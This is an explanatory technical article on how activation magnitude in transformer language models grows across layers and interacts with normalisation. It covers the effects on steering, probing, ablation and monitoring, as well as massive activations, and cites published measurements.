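# Activation magnitude in steering, probing, ablation and monitoring of language models

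## What is activation magnitude, and what does normalisation do to it?

Activation magnitude is the length of the vectors that a language model computes internally while it processes text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. A series of layers revises each vector, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these vectors represent. They mostly study direction, based on the widely held hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions. They pay less attention to length, although it varies greatly within a single model and determines how far adding another vector of a given size can turn the original.

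### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has two sub-layers: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network (often called an MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither one overwrites the token's vector. Each computes an output and adds it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attention}(\ldots), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(\ldots)$$

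The running total is called the residual stream. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein credit Elhage and colleagues (2021) with picturing it as a shared communication channel that every layer writes into and every later layer reads from. Here, an activation is the residual-stream vector $h$ of one token at one layer. Its number of coordinates, $d$, is the model's width. In Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 family of open models, the smallest has a width of 2,304 and the largest 4,608 (*Gemma 2*, 2024).

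Any activation other than zero splits into two parts,

$$h = r\,u, \qquad r = \lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{h_1^2 + \dots + h_d^2}, \qquad u = h/r,$$

where $r$ is the norm, or magnitude, and $u$ is the direction, a vector of length 1. Take three coordinates instead of thousands and let $h = (1, 2, 2)$. Then $r = \sqrt{1+4+4} = 3$ and $u = (1/3,\, 2/3,\, 2/3)$. The vector $(10, 20, 20)$ has the same direction and a norm of 30.

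*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) uses this split to define a concept score as the cosine $c = u \cdot s$ between the activation and a unit vector $s$ representing a concept. If $s = (0, 0, 1)$, both example vectors score 2/3, but the dot product $h \cdot s$ is 2 for the first and 20 for the second.

A tenfold gap is plausible. Norms grow several-fold between the early and late layers of typical models, and a few tokens have much larger jumps, such as the 310-fold spike that Gahtan and colleagues report at the first token in Llama-3.1-8B.

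### Four things researchers do with activations

Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) writes the operation as $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient.

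Probing means training a small classifier, usually linear, on stored activations to predict a property of the text, such as its sentiment. If the classifier succeeds on new text, the activations contain information about that property, though the model may not use it.

Ablation means removing or replacing part of an activation and measuring what changes. For example, in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped whole layers of Llama models and, in other runs, replaced a token's activation with the average over many examples.

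Activation monitoring computes a score from a model's activations during use and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The score can come from a probe or from a cruder measure, such as the activation norm.

### What a layer reads

In most models a sub-layer does not read the stream raw. A normalisation step first rescales the activation to a standard size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the models that use RMSNorm for this, the method that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced:

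$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} h_i^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a list of learned gains, one per coordinate, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the $d$ coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$:

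$$\text{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

Zhang and Sennrich suspected that layer normalisation helped because of the rescaling, and that subtracting the mean was unnecessary. Removing the subtraction gave comparable results and cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent, depending on the model.

Now leave out $\varepsilon$ for a moment. The sum of squares in RMSNorm is $r^2$, so the denominator is $r/\sqrt{d}$, and the formula collapses to

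$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \sqrt{d}\; u.$$

The output does not depend on the norm of $h$, because multiplying $h$ by any positive number $a$ also multiplies the denominator by $a$, and the two factors cancel. In the example, $(1, 2, 2)$ has a root mean square of 1.73 and $(10, 20, 20)$ has one of 17.3, but with all gains at 1, RMSNorm maps both to $(0.58, 1.15, 1.15)$. LayerNorm maps both to $(-1.41, 0.71, 0.71)$. Every normalised activation lies on one surface. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) describes the surface for RMSNorm as an ellipsoid centred on zero. For LayerNorm, the centre moves to $\beta$.

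The constant $\varepsilon$ noticeably affects this only for very short vectors. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) sets it to $10^{-6}$ by default in its code. With that value and a width of 4,096, $\varepsilon$ starts to matter when $r$ falls to around 0.06. At $r = 10$, it changes the output by about 0.002 per cent.

This cancellation is the best reason for ignoring the norm. If an activation becomes fifty times longer, the next sub-layer still receives the same input and computes the same output. The argument holds completely at the end of the network, where models of this type apply one last normalisation before they predict a token, so rescaling the final activation doesn't change the prediction.

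### Why the length matters anyway

Everywhere before the end, the sub-layer's output goes back into the stream, and the stream itself has not shrunk to standard size. If $F$ stands for the sub-layer, the update is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\text{Norm}(h)).$$

Since $F$ depends only on the direction $u$, it produces the same output for $h$ and for $10h$. Adding that output changes the direction of $10h$ less, because $10h$ is ten times as long. Suppose that for $u = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3)$ the sub-layer outputs $(2, -1, 0)$, which is perpendicular to $u$. Adding this to $h = (1, 2, 2)$ gives $(3, 1, 2)$, a rotation of 37 degrees. Adding it to $10h = (10, 20, 20)$ gives $(12, 19, 20)$, a rotation of 4 degrees. The next sub-layer therefore receives two different directions, and the computations differ from there on. The network as a whole is not scale-invariant, even though the output of a single sub-layer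 is.

Csordás and colleagues point out that as outputs accumulate in the residual stream, an output of fixed size changes the stream's direction less in later layers. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but most training runs use weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

### How sensitive the next read is to a small edit

The same reasoning applies to an edit that a researcher makes. Add a small vector $\delta$ to $h$. To first order, the norm changes by $u \cdot \delta$, the part of the edit that lies along $h$. Applying the quotient rule to $u = h/r$ gives

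$$\Delta u \;\approx\; \frac{\delta}{r} - \frac{h\,(u \cdot \delta)}{r^2} \;=\; \frac{1}{r}\,(I - u u^{\top})\,\delta.$$

The matrix $I - uu^{\top}$ removes the part of $\delta$ that lies along $u$, so an edit that only lengthens or shortens the activation has no effect on the next read. The part perpendicular to $h$ remains, divided by $r$. Multiplying the result by $\sqrt{d}$ and by the gains gives the change in the RMSNorm output. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from $h$ first and then follows the same rule, so adding the same number to every coordinate also has no effect there.

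The same matrix appears in Zhang and Sennrich's analysis of training gradients, which shows that it shrinks by a factor of $k$ when the input grows by a factor of $k$. This effect is large enough to cause problems in practice. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 open models, reports that weight decay had made token embeddings (the vectors that start the stream) very short, which can produce large gradients in early layers. The developers therefore exempted embeddings from weight decay.

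The effect of an edit therefore depends on its relative strength, its length divided by the norm of the activation. The table gives exact values for an edit perpendicular to $h$. The concept score is the cosine between the activation and the direction of the edit, and it is zero before the edit.

| Norm before | Length of edit | Relative strength | Turn | Norm after | Concept score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
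| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 5.7° | 10.05 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.1° | 50.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 26.6° | 11.18 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 5.7° | 50.25 | 0.10 |

An edit of length 5 to an activation of norm 50 changes its direction as much as an edit of length 1 changes the direction of an activation of norm 10. In a model of width 4,096, the normalised vector has length 64 if the gains are 1. For a unit edit, the formula then gives a shift of 6.4 when $r = 10$ and 1.28 when $r = 50$.

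The formula is accurate only for small edits. For the third row it predicts a turn of 28.6 degrees, which is slightly too large. The error grows with the edit, because a perpendicular push can never turn a vector by more than 90 degrees, however long the push is.

The formula also covers only one read. For a whole sub-layer, the derivative is the identity, which carries the edit forward along the stream, plus a term for the sub-layer's reaction to the edit. *Mix-LN* (2024) points out that the second term shrinks as the scale of the stream grows, so the derivative approaches the identity. However, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* cautions that each later sub-layer responds non-linearly to what it reads. The eventual effect of an added vector is therefore not predictable just because layers communicate by addition, and whether steering works has to be tested empirically.

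### Models that also normalise the output

All this assumes that normalisation sits at the input of each sub-layer. The first transformers instead normalised the stream itself after every addition, which holds $r$ near a fixed value. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that training this design needed a delicate warm-up phase with tiny steps. Without the warm-up, a German-to-English translation model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with about 34 with it. Moving normalisation to the input made the warm-up unnecessary, but then nothing holds the stream to a fixed length. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the input-only design has since become the standard.

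*Gemma 2* describes another arrangement, with RMSNorm on both the input and the output of each sub-layer:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \text{Norm}\big(F(\text{Norm}(h))\big)$$

*Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained from scratch with double normalisation and with input-only normalisation. At 1.5 billion parameters, the double-normalisation models averaged 56.6 on the paper's benchmarks and the input-only models averaged 53.7.

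The second normalisation gives every sub-layer's write a length of $\sqrt{d}$ before the gains act on it, whatever the sub-layer computed. Reads stay scale-invariant. In a model that normalises only sub-layer inputs, such as Llama, an edit can make a later sub-layer's write longer or shorter. In Gemma 2, an edit can change the write's direction but has little effect on its length, and the learned gains largely determine how fast the residual stream grows. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with $L$ layers whose output gains are initialised at $1/\sqrt{L}$, so each write in a 64-layer model would start training with a length of $\sqrt{d}/8$.

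The equations in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* normalise the output of each sub-layer but not the input, although Kim and colleagues and Kan and colleagues both class OLMo 2 with Gemma 2. Its feed-forward networks read the unnormalised stream, so doubling $h$ doubles their input. Because these networks are non-linear, this may change the direction of their output, and normalising the output afterwards cannot undo that change. The main argument for ignoring the norm therefore fails for this family.

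Leaving out the output normalisation can also distort an analysis. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) splits the writes of an OLMo-3 model, which has the same design, into contributions from individual attention heads, the parallel units inside attention. The reconstruction should equal 1. It came to 3.05 without the output normalisation and 0.9999 with it. For Llama-3.1, it came to 1.0008 without any correction.

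### What the 1/r rule means for each method

A steering coefficient is hard to interpret without the activation's norm. Adding a perpendicular unit vector with $\alpha = 5$ turns an activation of norm 10 by 27 degrees, but one of norm 50 by only 6 degrees. Aparin and Gaintseva stress that adding $\alpha s$ changes the norm as well as the angle. The new norm is $\sqrt{r^2 + 2\alpha r c + \alpha^2}$, where $r$ is the original norm and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the activation and $s$. Someone who wants the same effect at two layers has to decide whether to match the coefficient, the relative strength $\alpha / r$ or the final angle.

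A linear probe's score, $w \cdot h + b = r\,(w \cdot u) + b$, depends on the activation's norm $r$ as well as its direction $u$. With $w = (0, 0, 1)$ and $b = -5$, the probe gives $(1, 2, 2)$ a score of $-3$ and $(10, 20, 20)$ a score of $+15$. It therefore classifies the two activations differently, even though a sub-layer that normalises its input would process them identically. This dependence on the norm could help the probe if the norm happens to correlate with the property being probed, or it could make the probe fail on text where norms differ.

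Ablating a concept direction removes the component of $h$ along it, which reduces the norm from $r$ to $r\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. The next normalisation then amplifies everything that remains. With a concept score of 0.6, the norm falls to $0.8r$, and normalisation scales the remaining components up by a quarter. Replacing an activation with an average also shortens it, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. For example, two perpendicular activations of norm 10 average to a vector of norm 7.1. A change in the output may therefore be due to the missing content, the altered length or both.

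A monitor could base an alarm on the norm, which is one number per token and takes very little computation. But in the last row of the table, an edit that turns an activation of norm 50 by almost 6 degrees changes its norm by only half a per cent. An alarm can detect that change only if the norms of ordinary tokens vary by less.

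## How does the norm change from layer to layer, and why?

In most language models, activation norms grow from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the average norm grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, a nearly fivefold increase overall. These figures come from dozens of prompts that GPT-4 wrote to resemble the model's training text, plus a few handwritten ones. The growth is close to exponential, both on average and for individual tokens, except at the first position, where norms are far larger.

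The norm grows faster in smaller models. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the standard deviation of an activation's coordinates (proportional to the norm when their mean is zero) rises from about 2 to nearly 16. This is an average increase of about 21 per cent per layer, and the rate increases with depth. Meta's OPT models also have long stretches of exponential growth. Growth is a strong tendency, but in some of the GPT-Neo and Pythia models, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, the norm falls in the later layers.

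### Adding vectors usually makes them longer

Part of the explanation is geometric. The formula for the norm after steering also applies to a layer's write $w$. A write perpendicular to an activation of norm $r$ always lengthens it, and a write shortens it only if the cosine between the two is below $-\lVert w \rVert / 2r$. For a write one tenth as long as the activation, that threshold is $-0.05$. Two random directions in GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.025 of zero, so the cosine won't fall below the threshold layer after layer by chance. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, conclude that addition alone biases the norm upwards unless layers systematically write against the residual stream.

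The norm rises faster when the writes point in similar directions. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works through the case of independent writes of length 1. Their squared lengths add, so the norm after $L$ writes is about $\sqrt{L}$. If all the writes point the same way, their lengths add and the norm is $L$. Figliolia and Millidge expect nearly linear growth early in training, when layer outputs still point roughly the same way as the token's embedding.

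Neither case produces exponential growth. If the writes are perpendicular and equal in length, the ninetieth increases the residual stream's norm by only about half a per cent. For the norm to keep growing at a steady 4.5 per cent, later layers have to write longer vectors.

The triangle inequality gives a lower limit on how much they must write. A sum of vectors can't be longer than the sum of their lengths, so if the norm grows by a factor $g$ in one layer,

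$$g - 1 \;\le\; \frac{\lVert a \rVert + \lVert m \rVert}{r},$$

where $a$ and $m$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP. At $g = 1.045$, the two outputs must have a combined length of at least 4.5 per cent of the stream. That minimum suffices only if both point exactly along the stream. A single perpendicular write would need to be 30 per cent as long as the stream, because $\sqrt{1.045^2 - 1} \approx 0.30$.

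In GPT-2 XL, the vectors that layers add to the residual stream are too short to account for the measured growth in its norm if they are uncorrelated with the stream, but perfect alignment would produce much more growth. The layers must therefore be partly reinforcing what the stream already contains.

### Larger weights, or a leak through normalisation?

If normalisation removes the stream's length from a sub-layer's input, how can the sub-layer's output grow with that length?

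One possibility is that later layers have larger weights or normalisation gains, so they turn inputs of the same size into longer outputs. Training would then have built the growth rate into the parameters. The other possibility is that some property of the activation, perhaps the number of distinct features in it, survives normalisation and affects the length of the output.

An MLP can turn inputs of equal length into outputs of different lengths. Take $x = \tfrac12(-1, 1, -1, 1)$ and $y = \tfrac12(-1, 1, 1, 1)$, both of length 1. Suppose the MLP has two hidden units, with weights $100\,(-1, 1, -1, 1)$ and $100\,(-1, 0, 1, 0)$. The first responds to an alternating pattern, and the second to a difference between the first and third coordinates. The vector $x$ gives them inputs of 200 and 0, and $y$ gives them 100 and 100. A sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, turns these into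 approximately $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, 1)$, which have lengths of about 1.12 and 1.41.

Evidence from GPT-2 XL mostly supports the first possibility. Each layer has 25 attention heads, and each head multiplies what it reads from other tokens by a fixed matrix before adding it to the stream. The sizes of these matrices grow with depth at about the same rate as the real attention outputs. The absolute sizes match less well: when random vectors of standard size pass through all 25 matrices, the sum is about five times as long as the real output. Random vectors may be a poor model of real activations, and the calculation also ignores how heads distribute their attention, which may fall more on tokens that contribute little.

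The MLPs allow a cleaner test, in which every MLP receives random vectors with mean 0 and variance 1. The inputs are statistically the same at every layer, so any growth in the output from layer to layer must come from the parameters. Between layers 30 and 43, the outputs grow at the same rate as the real MLP outputs. But the random vectors activate about four times as many hidden units as real activations do, and the outputs are much longer than the real ones. The random vectors may contain more features, which would lengthen the output if the second possibility is correct. The test therefore shows that the parameters can produce the growth in those layers, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the content of the stream.

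The sizes of the MLP weight matrices and biases also don't rise at close to 4.5 per cent per layer. But the fraction of active hidden units rises exponentially from about layer 5 to layer 20, and it does so for random inputs too. So the parameters of later MLPs seem to produce longer outputs partly by activating more units, which comparing weight sizes alone would not show.

If the growth is in the normalisation gains rather than the weights, weight decay limits late layers less than Csordás and colleagues, and Figliolia and Millidge, assume. Developers often exempt the gains from weight decay, so a larger gain can enlarge everything the sub-layer reads without adding to the penalty. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* considers the gains the likely source of large late outputs, because training penalises the weights. The measurements on GPT-2 XL can't show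 which of the two grows, because they merge each gain into the weights that follow it.

### Is old content hard to remove?

The most appealing explanation for why training favours norm growth is that later layers can outweigh content from earlier layers more easily than they can cancel it.

To delete a vector $v$ from the stream, a layer has to write exactly $-v$, which is hard to do when the norm varies. Suppose an unwanted concept has a concept score of 0.6. Its component has length 30 in an activation of norm 50, but length 60 in one of norm 100. If the two activations have the same direction, the layer writes the same output for both. A write of length 30 then removes the concept from the first activation but leaves half of it in the second. Figliolia and Millidge describe the same problem, in which a layer can match the norm only on average and so overshoots or undershoots on tokens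 with unusual norms. Writing new content slightly larger than before avoids this, because it reduces the old content's share of the activation without having to match its length.

The EleutherAI models whose norms fall are hard to reconcile with this account. Their later layers must be adding vectors that point partly opposite to the residual stream, which should be difficult under this account. The account could still hold if the norm is predictable enough for each layer to learn its typical value at that depth.

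In the measurements below, the norm at the last token of a prompt varies by less than 10 per cent around its mean on average at three-quarters depth in Llama and Qwen models. A write sized for the average norm would therefore typically leave less than a tenth of the unwanted component.

Layers in a modern model do seem to erase a good deal. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine between each layer's write and the existing stream in Llama 3.1 70B. It is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for the next few layers, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half of the network. It turns positive around the middle, and later layers reinforce what is already there. They warn that a layer may write new content while it erases old content, which the cosine alone would not show. The norm still grows overall in this model despite widespread erasure, so "hard to cancel" is at best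 a partial explanation. It fits better where norms are unpredictable, but there is no comparable evidence that it was the reason in GPT-2 XL.

### How long early outputs keep their influence

As the norm of the residual stream grows, the outputs of earlier layers become smaller relative to it. For example, a layer might add a vector of length 5 to a stream of norm 100. If the norm then grows by 5 per cent per layer, it reaches 432 after 30 layers, and the vector's length falls from 5 per cent of the norm to 1.2 per cent. Perhaps late layers could then function without any early outputs.

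The effective layer horizon is the smallest $k$ for which a model behaves essentially the same when each layer's input is rebuilt from the outputs of only the previous $k$ layers. The test is how well the model still predicts text. A short horizon would simplify the search for circuits, the chains of components that carry out a particular computation, because it would rule out chains that skip many layers.

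For GPT-2 XL the experiment shows no sharp cut-off. The unmodified model has a loss (its average error in predicting the next token) of 3.14. The loss is nearly 9 with the shortest horizons and falls smoothly as $k$ increases, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. A layer's output therefore remains useful for well over ten layers. This is consistent with the measured growth in the norm, which is slow enough that an output keeps 64 per cent of its relative length after 10 layers and a third after 25.

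However, some of the curve's improvement at long horizons comes from leaving more of the model intact. A horizon of 25, for example, doesn't affect the first 25 layers, because they have no older outputs to lose. Applying the limit only from layer 20 onwards would allow a fair comparison of horizons up to 20, but would leave the earlier layers untested. GPT-2 small, with its 12 layers, seems too shallow to have a measurable horizon.

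### Norm profiles in newer models

Growth is not always exponential in newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, run on the opening lines of *Moby-Dick*, the norm grows roughly linearly and is about equal to the layer number. The percentage growth per layer therefore falls with depth, from about 7 per cent at layer 15 to about 3 per cent at layer 30. The exact values are uncertain because they come from one passage, but the contrast with GPT-2 XL, where the norm grows by a constant percentage per layer, is large.

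Csordás and colleagues used ten school-level maths problems to measure the norm of what each layer adds to the residual stream, relative to the norm of the stream itself. In Llama 3.1 70B, the stream grows faster than the layers' additions. The ratio is fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply around the middle and recovers only in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions have a similar profile. In the Qwen 3 family the ratio falls less, especially in the 14B model, and in the 32B model the late layers contribute more than the early ones. Late layers can therefore still contribute substantially to a growing stream, because training can compensate for the growth, as it evidently does in some models.

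A layer's write can affect the prediction even when it is small relative to the residual stream. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, later layers' computations barely changed, but the prediction for the current token changed about as much as when they skipped an earlier layer. They interpret the late layers as independently refining the next prediction.

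Similarity between neighbouring layers does not prove that a model wastes its depth. Gahtan and colleagues compute an "effective depth" from how similar the activations at different layers are. Even if every layer's output were unrelated to all the others, the running total of those outputs would change so gradually that this index would stay below 2, whatever the number of layers. Real models with 7 billion or more parameters score between 1.15 and 2.30. Accumulation alone would therefore produce much of the similarity between late layers.

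### How much norms vary between prompts

Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much the norm varies around its average at each layer, using seven models and ten collections of text, including news, stories, scientific papers and code. They report the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It is typically around 10 to 15 per cent in the intermediate layers of Llama and Qwen models, and in every model it is lowest after the last layer. The table gives their figures at three-quarters depth.

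| Model | Last prompt token, average | Last prompt token, range over collections | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 4.5–9.1% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 5.2–13.2% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 5.0–14.6% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 4.5–13.4% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 4.7–9.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 4.7–9.0% | 11.0% |
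| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 17.5–88.1% | 21.1% |

The answer depends heavily on which tokens one counts. Pooling all the tokens of a prompt raises the figure to 140 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 479 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because this includes the outliers at the first position. In most of the instruction-tuned models, the mean norm at a given layer barely changes from one position to the next during generation. It is much less stable in the base Llama model when that model generates freely.

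At the last prompt token, Gemma 2's norm varies several times as much as that of any Llama or Qwen model, with the spread ranging from 17.5 per cent on biomedical questions to 88 per cent on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect the extra normalisation that Gemma 2 applies to the output of each sub-layer. It isn't obvious how this would increase the variation, since standardising the length of each write should make norms more uniform. The variation would have to come from differences in how closely successive writes align in direction, or from gains so uneven across coordinates that writes in some directions come out much longer than in others. The sample includes only one Gemma model, so the data can't separate the effect of the normalisation from that of other features peculiar to the family.

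### What training adds to the architecture

Kim and colleagues tracked the variance of activations, which is proportional to the squared norm when the mean is zero, during the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With normalisation only at the input of each sub-layer, the variance at the start of training rises linearly with depth, as expected when randomly initialised layers write unrelated vectors. After training on several billion tokens, it rises exponentially, which shows that the architecture alone doesn't produce the exponential profile.

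When a model normalises each sub-layer's output as well as its input, each sub-layer adds a roughly constant amount of variance. The variance therefore grows almost linearly with depth, and the norm again grows roughly as $\sqrt{L}$. Kan and colleagues prove a looser limit for the same design, in which the variance grows at most quadratically and the magnitude at most linearly. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues' approximation treats the writes as uncorrelated, while the limit also has to cover writes that all point the same way. Kan and colleagues find no such limit for models that normalise only the input.

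*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on activation variance in input-only models, which grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. Llama 3.1 8B falls within these bounds, since its norm grows roughly linearly and its variance therefore grows roughly quadratically. The derivation assumes that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Trained networks violate this assumption, as the partial alignment in GPT-2 XL shows.

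Their main concern is the upper end of the range. They bound the sensitivity of the network's output to its first activation by a product over layers,

$$\prod_{\ell} \left(1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_\ell} + \frac{B}{\sigma_\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation at layer $\ell$ and $A$ and $B$ are constants. If $\sigma_\ell$ grows exponentially, the factors approach 1 so quickly that the product stays finite however many layers there are. Very deep layers then pass their input on almost unchanged.

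Experiments support the link to normalisation. Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models and found that most of the deep layers made little difference to scores on a broad knowledge test. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalises the stream itself, the deep layers mattered most. They found the same contrast between two small models they trained to differ only in where normalisation is applied. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also reports that the variance at the last layer rises when a model of fixed width gets more layers.

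### Designs that limit growth

If norm growth makes the late layers less effective, limiting that growth should help them. Sun and colleagues multiply the output of each normalisation step by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the layer number, so that deeper sub-layers receive smaller inputs. This lowers the theoretical upper bound on the variance from exponential to less than quadratic growth, and it reduced training loss in models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters.

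The scaling may not have done so by making better use of depth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied the same scaling and found no improvement on three measures of how much a model uses its later layers. Computation moved towards the earlier layers instead. One plausible reason is that smaller inputs to the late layers shrink what those layers add to the residual stream, as well as the stream itself.

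*SiameseNorm* (2026) reports a second negative result. Raising the residual stream's initial norm from about 2 to about 45 flattened the norm profile over the early layers but worsened perplexity by 0.4. Flattening the profile evidently doesn't improve a model by itself. Perplexity probably worsened because what the early layers add is small relative to the larger initial embedding.

Figliolia and Millidge change the update itself. They store the norm separately from the direction and let each layer decide only how far to turn the direction. Their first version multiplied each layer's output by the current norm, so that the same output would always cause the same turn. It was highly unstable. Layer outputs early in training point largely along the stream, so each layer multiplied the norm by a factor greater than 1, and the factors compounded into exponential growth. The final version removes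 the part of each write that lies along the stream and rescales the rest, so the norm grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + \alpha_\ell^2 m_\ell^2},$$

where $\alpha_\ell$ is a learned limit for the layer and $m_\ell$, between 0 and 1, depends on the direction of the input.

The models compared had 18 to 40 layers and the same total number of parameters. The new design had a lower training loss at every depth, and its advantage widened as models got deeper. It raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from 50.8 to 51.7 per cent at 18 layers and from 51.5 to 53.4 per cent at 40. The norm was up to 120 times smaller than in the standard models. The total angle through which the layers turned an activation kept rising in proportion to depth, whereas in the standard models it levelled off. This is the best evidence that norm growth causes the weakness of late layers.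 However, the design also adds an input-dependent gate and centres every write on zero, and either change may account for part of the gain.

Other designs limit the numbers without changing the balance between layers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model that normalises both the input and the output of each sub-layer and also divides the accumulated stream by the square root of the number of writes so far. With $w_n$ as the $n$th write, the update amounts to

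$$h_n = \sqrt{\tfrac{n-1}{n}}\; h_{n-1} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\, w_n .$$

When a model divides the residual stream to limit the stream's growth, the norm stays constant if the layers' writes are uncorrelated and equally long. Dividing the whole stream doesn't change its direction, so each layer's share is the same as in a plain sum. The division keeps values in a range that computer arithmetic handles well, but a flat norm profile in such a model doesn't show how much its late layers contribute.

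*KiteNorm* (2026) returns to the original design, which normalises the stream itself, and tries to make deep versions trainable with several changes, including a penalty on activation variance during training.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) distinguishes all such attempts to restrain what enters or leaves the stream from a newer approach that replaces the single running total. The leading example is Attention Residuals, from the team behind the Kimi models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the team calls the shrinking share of each layer "dilution". As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, each layer in this design reads a weighted average of all earlier outputs,

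$$a_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_{\ell,i}\, v_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{\ell,i} = 1,$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, the other $v_i$ are the layers' outputs, and the weights $\alpha_{\ell,i}$ are positive and depend on the content of those outputs. An average of this kind can't be longer than the longest vector in it, so depth alone no longer inflates the norm. A layer can also give an early output a large weight, however many layers have written since. To save memory, one variant adds up the outputs within blocks of layers and averages over the blocks, and inside a block the norm can still accumulate in the old way.

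## Why do a few tokens have norms far larger than the rest?

The growth described so far affects every token and builds up over many layers. A few tokens also gain a handful of enormous coordinates, often within a single early layer, and these account for almost all of their norm. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Their working definition is a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the layer's median.

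In Llama-2-7B, the median activation magnitude is 0.2 and the four largest are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. These four occur in two of the 4,096 coordinates and belong to two tokens: the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. The two largest alone give a norm of about 3,000, compared with roughly 20 for an ordinary token.

The spikes occur in the same coordinates for every text, but which tokens spike depends on the model. In GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B, only the first token does. In Mistral 7B and Llama-2-70B, punctuation marks and words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of", also spike. Almost any token spikes in the first position. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tried every vocabulary item there in seven Llama and Qwen models, and at least 98 per cent spiked in each model. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings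 had barely changed during training.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 newer models on the same 5,000 texts. They count 20 that meet the 2024 definition, although the values they list for two of these (Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B) fall short of the required ratio. The largest activation is below 200 in some Qwen3.5 models and 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B. Within a family, the largest activation is usually higher in bigger models, but the differences between families are much greater.

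### One layer writes the spike and later layers carry it

In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced, one or two early sub-layers write the extreme values. These values stay in the residual stream through the middle of the network, where sub-layers add hundreds of times less to the same coordinates. Near the end, one or more sub-layers cancel the extreme values by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward network of layer 2 writes the extreme values and that of layer 31 cancels them.

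Not every model has this profile. Chen and colleagues saw a jump followed by a plateau in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, but a more gradual build-up in Gemma and Qwen3.5. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token's norm spikes again in the last two layers of Qwen3-4B.

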